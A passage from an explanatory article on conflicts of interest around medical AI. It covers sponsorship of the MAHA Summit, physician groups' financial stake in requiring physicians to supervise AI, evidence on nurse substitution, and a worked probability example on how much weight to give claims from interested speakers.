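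Tony Lyons, who runs MAHA Center, defended the sponsorship as part of building "the biggest movement we can possibly build". The centre says it plans the event independently of the government, but the MAHA Summit agenda listed an HHS deputy general counsel as moderator of a panel of three chief executives. Their companies are developing psychedelic drugs, which would need FDA approval. Glenn Cohen, a bioethics expert at Harvard Law School, told Perrone he was surprised that Kennedy, who distrusts the food industry, didn't see the risk that "market incentives may diverge from the public good".

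None of this shows that sponsors' money changed what Kennedy said. In December 2025, nine months before the summit, his department had already promised patients AI that reads their medical records. He also has a political interest in the claim, because patients who defer less to medical societies may be less likely to side with them against him on vaccines.

The physician groups have a financial interest in requiring AI to work under a physician, because the rule guarantees their members a paid role in care that AI might provide more cheaply. It also preserves physicians' authority. The AMA has campaigned for years against letting nurse practitioners work independently, citing patient safety. A 2018 Cochrane review of 18 randomized trials found that trained nurses working in place of primary care doctors probably achieve equal or better health outcomes for many patients. That finding is a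 good reason to ask for evidence when the AMA says that care requires a physician, though it doesn't show that the AMA is wrong about AI, since a nurse can examine a patient and a chatbot can't.

A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but isn't evidence that it's false. Suppose the claim that AI beats doctors at some task is as likely to be true as false, and a company that sells the AI would make the claim whenever it was true and 80% of the time when it was false. Hearing it from the company should raise your confidence only slightly, from 50% to 56%. An independent researcher might make the claim 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, so hearing it from the researcher would raise your confidence from 50% to 90%.

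The same reasoning applies to doctors who defend the value of physical examinations they are paid to do, and to the *JAMA* authors who invest in AI. Claims that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. The AMA accepts in its August framework that physicians needn't keep every task they perform today, and the internists' group accepts that AI could occasionally make simple decisions alone. Researchers, including OpenAI employees, reported that Penda's patients were not clearly better off when clinicians used a tool built on OpenAI's model.
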